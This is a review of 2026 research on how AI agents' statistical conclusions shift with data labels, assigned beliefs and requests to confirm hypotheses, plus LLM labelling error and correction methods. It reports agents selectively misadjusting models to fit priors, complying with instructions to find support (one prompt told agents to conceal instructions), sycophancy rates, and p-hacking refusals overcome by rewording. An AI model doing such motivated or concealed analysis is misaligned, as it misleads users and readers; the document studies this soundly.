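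Anyone who picks a model for its low sycophancy may get one that also rejects good advice. In a test where half of the suggestions would have corrected a mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a trustworthy source, Opus adopted only 27% of them and Sonnet 98%. Opus hardly distinguished the user from the better source, and it rejected many corrections that it should have accepted. Prompts that warned the models against sycophancy made them less responsive to good sources as well as to users.

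A low rate of changed answers can also understate how much a user's claim affects a model. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer changes only when the claim outweighs the model's confidence in its first answer. If two models give a claim the same weight, the more confident one will change its answer less often. To separate the claim's influence from the model's confidence, a test has to measure the probability of each answer before and after the claim.

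## Do AI agents draw different conclusions from the same data when the task is described differently?

An AI agent can take a dataset and a question, choose a statistical model, write and run the code, and report a conclusion without further help. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 used such coding agents more than once a week, ranging from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers. Anthropic makes the agent that most of them used and recruited respondents for a study that offered accounts with it, so the sample probably leans towards people who like AI. Use has probably grown since the survey.

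An agent that carries out a whole analysis makes many choices, and the task description can influence any of them. In experiments from 2026, agents often drew opposite conclusions from identical numbers when the data had a different label, or when the instructions asked for results that supported a hypothesis. Assigning the agent a belief had much less effect.

### Human teams and identical agents

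People also draw different conclusions from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means equal odds of a red card and anything above 1 means higher odds for dark-skinned players. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant difference. Between them, the teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.

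Many readers took this as evidence that social science isn't credible. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and questioned that conclusion. Part of such a spread can arise because teams answer slightly different questions.

In 2022, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues published a larger study, in which 73 teams used the same surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026). By their count, only 8 of 72 human teams concluded in favour of the hypothesis. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions, so two teams with similar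 results could draw different conclusions.

Agents can also reach different conclusions when given identical tasks. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Anthropic's Claude Code the same instructions and ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One question was whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5% a year. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose over the period. The instructions did define how to measure the gap between buying and selling prices, and all 150 agents found that it had declined, with similar estimates.

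The choice of measure also depended on the model. To test whether prices follow a random walk, all 50 agents running Opus 4.6 compared price variance over different periods, while 87 of the 100 running Sonnet 4.6 measured how strongly successive price changes are correlated. Written criticism from other AI agents did not make the estimates more alike. Showing the agents five highly rated reports narrowed the spread of estimates by 80% to 99% for some measures, but much of this was imitation. Of the 87 agents that had used correlations, 62 switched to the method in the reports, so their later agreement is weak evidence of which method is better.

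The results of every experiment below need to be compared with this variation between runs. Running an agent once with each description can't show that the description affected its conclusions, and the same is true of testing a paraphrase with only one answer to each wording.

### Framing, prior belief and motivated reasoning

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) distinguishes between framing effects, prior-aligned effects and motivated reasoning. Yang defines a framing effect as any change in an agent's analysis or conclusion when the description of the subject changes but the numbers stay the same. The effect is prior-aligned if the conclusion moves towards what the agent already believed. Motivated reasoning means searching for, using or judging evidence selectively, in ways that favour that belief.

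"Framing" has a broader meaning here than in the previous section, where a framing added no information. Calling an exposure "alcohol" instead of "vaccination" does add information, because much is known about both. An analyst whose conclusions shift toward prior beliefs can therefore be reasoning soundly. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% probability to the claim that alcohol causes a certain cancer and a 2% probability to the same claim about a vaccine. The data are ten times as probable if the exposure causes the cancer as if it does not. Under Bayes' rule, the probability rises to 99% for alcohol but only to 17% for the vaccine, so the analyst should answer "yes" for alcohol and "no" for the vaccine even though the data are the same.

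By contrast, if someone asks for an estimate, such as the odds ratio in a set of records after adjusting for age and earlier illness, the calculation gives the same number whatever the exposure is. Even a sound conclusion can mislead a user who wanted to know what the data alone indicate. If the agent's "no" already relies partly on other knowledge about vaccines, a reviewer who combines it with that knowledge will count the knowledge twice.

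### The same numbers under different labels

Yang tested four agents on invented data about three subjects. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each subject, Yang generated ten versions of the data and put three labels on each version.

| Subject | Question | Least plausible label | Neutral label | Most plausible label | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
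| Medicine | Does the exposure cause throat cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Regular alcohol use | Yes (odds ratio about 1.8 to 1.9) |
| Elections | Did fraud add more than 0.5 points to the winner's margin? | United States, 2024 | Country X | Venezuela, 2024 | Yes (about 0.9 points) |
| Geopolitics | Would the attacker probably win decisively in 2028? | China against Taiwan | State A against State B | Turkey against Cyprus | Yes (58%) |

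Every agent analysed every labelled version five times, for a total of 1,800 runs. The agents could inspect the files, write code and fit any number of models. They had to report an estimate and a yes-or-no conclusion, and the instructions favoured neither answer. Yang did not assign the agents personas, whereas Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) did in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*.

To measure the agents' priors, Yang had each agent choose the more likely of two claims 162 times per subject, with varied wording and order. The agents' rankings matched the table, except that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the unnamed State A as the least likely to win. Because these choices don't give a probability for either claim, they can establish the direction in which a prior should shift the conclusion, but not how far.

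In all three subjects, agents answered "yes" most often under the most plausible label, less often under the neutral one and least often under the least plausible one. Their estimates followed the same order. The agents could reach different answers because each dataset allowed several defensible analyses. In the election data, for example, an agent could compare the disputed vote with earlier elections or with other races on the same ballot, and some of these comparisons put the fraud below the 0.5-point threshold. In the geopolitical data, an agent had to decide how much weight to give 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs.

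The largest differences were in medicine. GLM-5.2 concluded in all 50 runs that alcohol causes throat cancer, but when identical records were described as data on vaccination, it concluded in 12% of runs that vaccination causes it.

Unlike the other models, GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed its yes-or-no conclusions on medicine and geopolitics when the label changed, though its conclusions on elections still moved somewhat towards its prior beliefs. Yang's reading of its reasoning suggests that it often applied one fixed analytical rule whether or not the results agreed with those beliefs.

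### Adjusting for the wrong variables

The medical data made it easy to adjust for the wrong variable. An analyst should adjust for differences that existed before the exposure, such as age, because they could explain why exposed people have more cancer. But adjusting for something the exposure changed can hide part of its effect. Suppose drinking causes illnesses that lead to both more medication and more cancer. Comparing drinkers only with non-drinkers who take the same number of medicines would then remove some of the harm the study is meant to measure.

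Each of Yang's datasets contained 20,000 patient records. Adjusting for age, earlier illness and similar variables recovered the true odds ratio. Also adjusting for doctor's visits and medicines recorded after the exposure lowered the estimate, and some of these analyses found no effect or even a protective one. An agent that expected the vaccine to be harmless could therefore reach that answer by making this common statistical mistake.

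To see whether the agents made this mistake selectively, Yang created a second set of medical data in which the exposure had no effect. The mistake now had the opposite result, making a harmless exposure look harmful. The agents completed another 600 runs on these data. The table shows how much more often they answered "yes" for alcohol than for vaccination, and how often their preferred model contained the wrong adjustment.

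| Agent | Real effect: gap in "yes" answers | Real effect: wrong adjustment, alcohol / vaccine | No effect: gap in "yes" answers | No effect: wrong adjustment, alcohol / vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 points | 6% / 66% | 24 points | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70 | 0% / 8% | 44 | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88 | 40% / 72% | 56 | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | 0% / 0% | 6 | 0% / 0% |

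If an agent had an honest reason to treat the two exposures differently, such as thinking that vaccinated people differ from others in how often they see a doctor, it should prefer the extra adjustment for the vaccine in both sets of data. GLM-5.2 instead made the wrong adjustment more often for the vaccine when this hid a harmful effect, and more often for alcohol when it created one. Gemini showed the same reversal, though its 8% and 12% amount to four and six runs out of 50. Claude made the mistake in two thirds of its vaccine runs when this hid the harm, but never when it would have created a harmful effect of alcohol.

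The agents also tended to keep working after a sound model produced an unwelcome result. When the exposure was harmful, Claude ran an average of 4.5 more commands after first fitting the correct model for the vaccine, compared with 1.1 for alcohol. When the exposure was harmless, the averages were close (1.5 for the vaccine and 1.7 for alcohol).

Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, which seems right. A surprising result is itself a reason to suspect an error, so a careful analyst would also check more after finding that a vaccine nearly doubles the odds of cancer. The analyst might wonder whether vaccinated people see doctors more often and have their cancers found sooner, and adjust for visits for that reason. Yang's argument holds only if beliefs about how the variables are connected stay fixed while the results change, but a result can reasonably alter those beliefs.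 The extra commands are therefore weak evidence. The choice of a wrong model is better evidence, especially for GLM-5.2, because the variables' descriptions placed those variables in the follow-up period.

The wrong adjustment also explains less of the disagreement than the design might suggest. When the exposure was harmful, Gemini's preferred model included this adjustment in only 8% of the vaccine runs, yet Gemini answered "yes" 70 percentage points less often for the vaccine than for alcohol. It must therefore have answered "no" without making this mistake in at least 62% of the vaccine runs. When the exposure was harmless, Claude never preferred the wrong adjustment and reported nearly the same average odds ratio under every label, but it still blamed alcohol in 24% of runs and the vaccine in none. In these cases, the label affected how the agent interpreted its estimate more than it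 affected the estimate itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol was consistent but often wrong. When the exposure was harmless, it answered "yes" in 26% of the vaccine runs, 40% of the neutral runs and 32% of the alcohol runs. Claude was right in every vaccine run. A strong prior helps when it happens to match the data, but these data were invented, so there was no reason to expect a match.

### Clearer instructions

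Yang tried to reduce the effect by leaving GLM-5.2 fewer decisions to make. One version of the task stated that the target was the total causal effect of the exposure. Another also made it clearer in the list of variables that the visits and medicines came after the exposure.

| Task for GLM-5.2 | "Yes" for alcohol | "Yes" for the vaccine | Gap | Difference in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 12% | 88 points | 0.41 |
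| Names the total causal effect | 100% | 28% | 72 | 0.33 |
| Also clarifies the timing | 100% | 46% | 54 | 0.15 |

The clearest task description removed almost two thirds of the difference between the estimates but less than two fifths of the difference between the conclusions. This fits the results for Gemini and Claude. Better instructions about the statistical model can correct it, but the agent still has to decide whether an association in the records is causal, and its prior still influences that decision. Whether the prior should influence it depends on what the user wanted to know.

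This test covered only GLM-5.2, which already had the largest gap. All of Yang's agents also worked in a single session, with no one to question their choices. A knowledgeable user who saw the adjustment for later visits could have objected to it.

### A belief in the instructions

Yang's agents relied on their own priors, but in other experiments researchers told the agent what to believe. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the immigration question to Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. One prompt cast the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and wanted tougher immigration laws. Each agent did the analysis 20 times with this prompt and 20 times with a neutral one.

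Including the belief in the prompt had no detectable effect on the agents' estimates. For both agents, the average estimate was −0.008 standard deviations with the neutral prompt and −0.007 with the belief. Out of 20 runs per agent with each prompt, the number that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Both increases could be due to chance, but 20 runs are too few to rule out a real one. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Code's increase of 15 percentage points runs from roughly −8 to 38 points.

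Alizadeh and colleagues contrast this with the human teams. Borjas and Breznau (2026) found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with the models they chose and the results they reported. In Alizadeh and colleagues' own comparison, the third of teams most opposed to immigration had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third, a difference of about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Two of the 24 teams in each group supported the hypothesis. There is a contrast between people and agents, but it is very small.

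Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger test of assigned beliefs. They used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and three datasets:

- the football data from Silberzahn and colleagues' study;
- an experiment on whether AI tools slow programmers down;
- American election surveys, for the question of whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely.

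The instructions described the analyst in one of five ways. One description was neutral, one was of an analyst who suspected that the hypothesis was false, and one was of an analyst convinced that it was true. The other two told the analyst to look for support for the hypothesis, and the more extreme of these made that the overriding goal. Unlike the human studies, this experiment specified the exact quantity to estimate, so agents could not differ by answering different questions. Their estimates still differed, and on television news they ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed an audit.

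The sceptical and convinced analysts reached similar conclusions. Their rates of support differed only modestly, and their p-values were almost the same as the neutral analyst's. Silberzahn and colleagues also found that human analysts' prior beliefs did not explain their results.

An assigned belief has little effect, perhaps because telling a model that it believes something gives it no reason to believe it. The word "vaccine" has a large effect because the name of a familiar exposure brings in whatever the model learned about it in training. The two Bertran and Alizadeh prompts also asked for, or at least allowed, an ordinary analysis, which limits how far an assigned opinion can change the result. In Yang and Menczer's study of news outlets, an assigned political identity did shift the models' ratings, but that task asked only for the model's opinion, with no data to constrain it.

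### An instruction to find support

In their third prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, and Codex in 5, up from 3.

The estimates hardly changed. The share that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, both within the margin of error. But these shares cover every statistical model an agent ran, not just the ones it emphasised in its conclusion. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code ran an average of 53 models per analysis, about ten of which would have supported the hypothesis, so it already had enough favourable results to choose from. Codex had about four such models per analysis but rarely based its conclusion on them.

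Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's conclusions mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated what would count as support, for instance that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. When it was told to find support, only 8 of 20 plans did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis.

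When the agent was told to find support for the hypothesis, 18 runs supported it, so at least six of the eight runs with a written rule must have done so. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A written rule therefore did not keep the instructions from affecting the conclusion. Some of the rules had become easier to satisfy, and some runs may not have followed theirs. In one run, the agent settled on a rule that counted how many estimates pointed in the predicted direction after seeing that 16 of 18 did.

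Bertran and colleagues found large effects in all four models. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the analyst most strongly instructed to find support than with the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming experiment. The p-values also fell, at least for the football and programming data, so here the instruction changed the analysis and not just the conclusion. The prompts were more aggressive than Alizadeh and colleagues' because they called for an exhaustive search for the most favourable statistical model.

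A search of this kind can produce support for an effect that doesn't exist. If there is no effect, each independent test has a 5% chance of a significant result, so 20 tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Tests on the same data overlap, which lowers the figure, but an agent can run far more than 20.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full record of each analysis and rejected about a third of the 4,946 runs, leaving 3,303. It rejected 21% to 23% of the runs by neutral, sceptical and convinced analysts, and 57% of those with the strongest orders to find support. Among the runs that passed, the gap between the descriptions was smaller but remained. The auditor was also one of the four models under test, so it may have overlooked errors that it tends to make itself. A human reader who saw only the final report would have had much less information, especially because the most extreme prompt told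 the agent to conceal its instructions.

### Requests to show an effect

A request can suggest a conclusion without asking for anything improper. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. They asked the models either to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after merging, to "show" that they do, or to "show" that they don't. In this data, the merger had raised prices by an average of 4.17% by the end of the period, and a competent analysis of the whole period would find about 2%. Half of the models' 2,160 responses were about an otherwise identical dataset on shops.

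The strongest models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, shifted their estimates sharply towards zero when asked to show that prices had not risen, and tended to inflate them when asked to show a rise. Allen and Peterson conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, because the models that came closest to the truth under the neutral request often shifted most. They suggest that a model that can find more ways to analyse the data also has more ways to reach the answer the user wants.

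The way stability was measured may account for part of this trade-off between accuracy and stability. The measure divides the fall in a model's estimate by its estimate under the neutral request. A model that goes from 2% to 0% therefore gets the worst possible score for a move towards zero. One that goes from 20% to 18% loses only a tenth of its estimate, although it also fell by two points and its neutral estimate was far too high. The same fall in points thus gives a worse score to a model with a small neutral estimate, as the accurate models had in these data. The strong models' shifts are clear from the estimates themselves, but the trade-off across all 14 models is less certain.

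Allen and Peterson also recorded the effect as zero whenever a model reported no effect. If a model estimated a rise of 1.8% but reported no effect because the rise was insignificant, they would have recorded a lower estimate than the model had calculated. Some of the change in the recorded estimates could therefore come from the models' conclusions, as it did for Claude Code in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment.

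In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using four published papers that had found no effect. Both agents refused an explicit request to produce significant results and identified it as misconduct, but other wordings of the request could overcome these refusals.

A user can also get a preferred answer by repeating a neutrally worded request and discarding the reports that don't support it. Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of its neutral runs, so at that rate seven runs have a 52% chance of producing at least one supportive report. An analysis in Gao and Xiao's experiment typically cost about $3, so seven would cost little more than $20. Bertran and colleagues consider this abundance of analyses the main danger, because each report may be defensible on its own and a reader can't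 know how many others were produced.

### Why the results differ

These studies can look contradictory. Yang found that agents' prior beliefs strongly affect their conclusions, while Alizadeh and Bertran found that assigned beliefs have little effect. Alizadeh also found that an instruction to confirm does not change estimates, while Allen and Peterson found that a milder request does.

Relabeling the data changes what they are about, so an agent with good general knowledge has some reason to reach a different conclusion. Assigning the agent a belief leaves the subject and the task unchanged. Telling it to find support for a claim changes the task, and an agent that complies is doing what the user asked, even though its report misinforms anyone who doesn't know about the instruction. "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" falls between a belief and an instruction, because a person could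 mean it as a hypothesis to test or as an order. The stronger models seem to have taken it partly as an order.

The outcomes also differed in how much they left to the agent's judgment. An agent can change an estimate only by choosing another measure, sample or model. To draw a conclusion, it must also decide how much evidence is enough, and few of the tasks included a rule for this. Where the estimates are mixed or close to a threshold, a slight change in that decision can reverse the answer. In the immigration data, most estimates were not significant and the rest went in both directions, so an agent could cite some of them for almost any conclusion. Checking only whether the estimates were stable would have missed the change from 2 supportive runs to 18.

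Differences between the models may explain some of the remaining variation. The labels that changed Claude Opus 4.8's conclusions had little or no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the same was true of the instruction that changed Claude Code's conclusions when it was given to Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex both run on OpenAI models, but the versions and tasks were different, and GPT-5.2's conclusions shifted a good deal on the hospital data. No experiment has yet tested a changed label, an assigned belief and an instruction to confirm on the same models with the same data, so the sizes of the three effects are only roughly comparable.

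## How does prompt wording affect data that models produce?

Researchers also use language models to produce the data they analyse. A model can label 50,000 news articles by topic, or answer a survey as if it were 2,000 different voters, and the researcher then runs ordinary statistics on the results. Because the model's answers are the data, any effect of the prompt carries over into every later estimate. When recent models label texts, they agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, but their errors can still create, hide or reverse a difference between groups. Simulated survey respondents are less dependable, and the framing of a question can change their answers more than the choice of model does.

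### How labelling errors distort a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to compare how often two groups of politicians attack their opponents in speeches. Attacks appear in 50% of group A's speeches and 30% of group B's. A model labels every speech and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the speech contains an attack. For every 100 speeches in group A, it finds 45 of the 50 with attacks and wrongly flags 5 others, so the measured rate is 50%. In group B, it finds 27 of the 30 with attacks and wrongly flags 7 others, so the measured rate is 34%. The measured difference is therefore 16 points instead of 20.

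Errors that are equally common in both groups shrink a difference in this way, but errors that are more common in one group can do more damage. Suppose group B's speakers are often sarcastic, and a slightly broader wording of the instruction leads the model to count sarcasm as an attack. If false positives double from 10% to 20% in group B only, the model wrongly reports 14 attacks there instead of 7. Group B's measured rate rises to 41%, and the difference falls to 9 points. The same errors can also create a difference that doesn't exist. If both groups had a true rate of 30%, the measured rates would be 34% for group A and 41% for group B.

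If the true rate is p, and the model finds a share s of the true cases and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the expected measured rate is sp + f(1 − p). This formula doesn't include the number of speeches, so a larger sample narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure but doesn't remove the error.

| Speeches per group | Expected difference | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
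| 100 | 9 points | −5 to 23 |
| 1,000 | 9 points | 5 to 13 |
| 100,000 | 9 points | 8.6 to 9.4 |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval that includes the true 20 points, and only because the interval is so wide.

A labeller's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much its errors will distort a study's results. Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug study in *Benchmark Illusion* in which a labeller reads patients' records for adverse reactions. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. A labeller that made random errors in 15% of records produced an estimate of 0.62. Another was 94% accurate but missed a quarter of the reactions among treated patients, which lowered the estimate to 0.37 and made the drug look much safer than it is. A third was equally accurate but missed 30% of the reactions among untreated patients, which raised the estimate to 1.43.

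### How often the conclusion changes

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change the outcome of a study. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as recognising hate speech or the economic ideology of party manifestos. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task, some of them paraphrases. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and counted a result from model labels as wrong if its statistical significance or direction differed from the result with human labels.

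| Labels from | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random choice | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall error gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. By this measure, the smallest model's labels were hardly better than random ones.

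Some of these errors would also occur without a model, because a result close to the 5% significance threshold could easily change if people labelled a fresh sample of texts. The false positive rate approached 70% near that threshold, but errors remained common far from it, so borderline cases can't explain all of them.

Someone who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. These percentages are high partly because each hypothesis was tested with at least 90 combinations, and a single wrong result counted. Even with only the seven best models, at least one combination produced a false difference for 70% of the hypotheses.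 The 31% figure is a better guide for an analyst who picks one good model and one reasonable prompt before seeing the results.

Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict where errors would occur. Whether the prompt contained worked examples and how detailed it was accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain. This doesn't show that wording is harmless, because their statistical model explained only 15% of the total variation, and neither feature captures the difference between one paraphrase and another. The statistical model also included labelling accuracy as a separate predictor, which would absorb much of the benefit of a better prompt. The result is better evidence that adding examples or detail won't protect an analyst from false conclusions. High accuracy didn't reliably prevent them either. On one task, some labels had a weighted F1 score of 0.93 out of 1 and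 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

### Newer models and unclear instructions

These models date from 2025 or earlier. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers also labelled the same 100 texts per study, using the same instructions as the models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61. Leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, the other 12 models' agreement with the researchers ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers averaged 0.28 with each other, and the same 12 models scored 0.29 to 0.44.

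The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. When two of the researchers agreed on a text, the models matched the third researcher's label about 81% to 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the models matched the third about 65% of the time. For most models, small changes to the prompt altered the labels significantly more often on texts the researchers disagreed about. Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from instructions that leave it unclear how to label difficult texts.

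Results from one of the 14 tasks support this. The task was to decide whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. After the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with people was between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

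Baumann and colleagues, by contrast, found no relation between human agreement on a task and the rate of false conclusions. But they had removed the texts on which human labellers disagreed, so their data contained few of the cases that were hard for both people and models in the later study. The two studies also measured different things. A model can agree with people as often as people agree with one another and still make more of its errors in one group than in the other.

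Yang and Wang found errors large enough to matter in a real trial. The trial had tested a literacy programme on 5,494 American schoolchildren, and trained raters had scored their social studies essays. The programme's effect was 0.44 standard deviations based on the raters' scores. When eight models scored the essays with the same rubric, the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B. All eight estimates were positive and significant, so a reader could correctly conclude from any of them that the programme worked, but a school comparing its benefit with its cost would underestimate the benefit. The model whose scores correlated best with the raters' (0.73) didn't give the estimate closest to theirs. As McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, most evaluations test a single model or configuration, so they would miss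 this variation.

The number of texts in a prompt can also affect a model's answers. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked models whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was presumably always "no". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that answer for every review in all eight setups that presented one review at a time. When it received ten at a time, it attributed 11 to 13 of the 100 reviews to AI, perhaps because a batch suggests that some of the reviews in it are AI-written. Claude Opus 4.8, released three months later, never attributed more than two to AI.

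Thomas and colleagues also checked whether a setup that gives a false result with one model gives one with the next model released. This happened in 6 of 23 cases (26%), whereas 12% of all usable combinations of model and setup gave a false result. Four of the six cases involved batches, which suggests that several models share a weakness in handling that format.

A second task, on food diaries, was less informative. The models had to decide on which of two days a person ate fewer calories, and the researchers counted a false result whenever a model chose the second day at least 53 times in 100. False results recurred with the next model in 27% of cases, close to the 24% rate across all combinations. Most were therefore probably chance variation around 50%, not lasting effects of a prompt.

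### Correcting the estimate with human labels

An analyst can correct group-dependent errors by having people label a random subsample. Suppose each group in the first example contains 10,000 speeches, and people label 200 chosen at random from each. The model marks 41% of all the speeches in group B as containing attacks. Among the 200, it marks about 41% and people mark about 30%. The model's rate is therefore about 11 points too high in this group, and subtracting 11 from 41 gives a corrected rate of 30%.

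Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this correction for means, regressions and other quantities. For a mean, with N model-labelled texts and n texts that people have also labelled, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(X) − (1/n) Σ (f(X) − Y),

where f(X) is the model's label for a text and Y is the human one. The first sum runs over the N texts and the second over the n. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N) on either side, where V₁ is the variance of the model's errors, f(X) − Y, and V₂ is the variance of its labels. Since N is usually much larger than n, the width depends mostly on how variable the errors are and how many texts people check.

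| Labels used in each group | Expected difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 by the model, uncorrected | 9 points | ± 1.4 |
| 200 by people alone | 20 points | ± 9.4 |
| 10,000 by the model, corrected with 200 by people | 20 points | ± 7.2 |

The correction removes the bias but makes the interval much wider. Without the model, people would have to label about 344 speeches per group to reach ± 7.2, so the 10,000 model labels save only about 144 human ones. Adding millions more model labels would reduce the margin only to ± 7.0. More accurate model labels would save more work. If the model's errors vary more than the human labels do, this form of the correction is worse than using the human labels alone.

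*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which adjusts each text's label separately. The method first uses the texts that people checked to learn to predict the human label from the model's label and other information. It then replaces each text's label with g + (R/π)(Y − g), where g is the prediction, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person checked the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the text's probability of being checked. If people check 200 of 10,000 speeches chosen at random, π is 0.02, so the difference between Y and g is multiplied by 50 for each checked speech to account for the unchecked ones. The analyst can then use the adjusted values in an ordinary regression.

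In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction restores valid intervals in large samples, even if the model is heavily biased, provided that the analyst knows each text's probability of being checked (π) and that this probability is always above zero. The analyst can therefore check difficult texts more often, as long as they record the probabilities, but can't just check whichever texts are convenient.

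Baumann and colleagues tested the benefits and drawbacks of correcting for errors in model labels. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found a false difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. A related correction reduced this to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But corrections also raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave an overall error of about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. The benchmark was the result from the whole human-labelled dataset, often thousands of texts, so any method that relied on a small sample would miss some of the smaller differences.

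All these corrections assume the human label is correct, so for ambiguous texts they move the estimate towards what one particular team of people would have answered. Nakamura and colleagues instead propose reporting a range, counting every ambiguous text first as "no" and then as "yes". If 27% of speeches clearly contain an attack and 10% are ambiguous, the range is 27% to 37%. The range can become too wide to be useful, but it avoids giving a precise figure when the definition is disputed.

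### Models as survey respondents

To simulate a survey, a researcher describes a person in the prompt, perhaps by age, education and party, and asks the model to answer as that person. Social scientists call the resulting datasets silicon samples. The researcher must choose a model, its settings, the format of the description and how much to include in it. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* generated 252 versions of one silicon sample by varying such choices.

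In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh measured how much each choice affects the answers using Prompt Specification Curve Analysis. Their method involves listing the defensible prompts, running many of them and dividing the variance in the answers among the choices. They applied it to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They listed 2,592 combinations of model (six in all), persona, question framing, system instruction style, temperature and number of example answers.

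On gun control, the framing of the question accounted for 16% of the variance, the model for 6.5%, and each of the other four choices for no more than 6.5%. Taken separately, the six choices therefore explained less than half of the variance, and the rest must have come from combinations of choices or other sources of variation. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most, so an analyst can't learn from one question which choices will matter for the next.

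The difference between Democratic and Republican personas was more robust, with the same direction in 95% of specifications on two of the questions and 83% on the third. But on the questions that the researchers considered well posed, the gap was 1.7 to 2.2 times as large as among real respondents. Averaging over many prompts would make the estimate more stable but would not correct this exaggeration.

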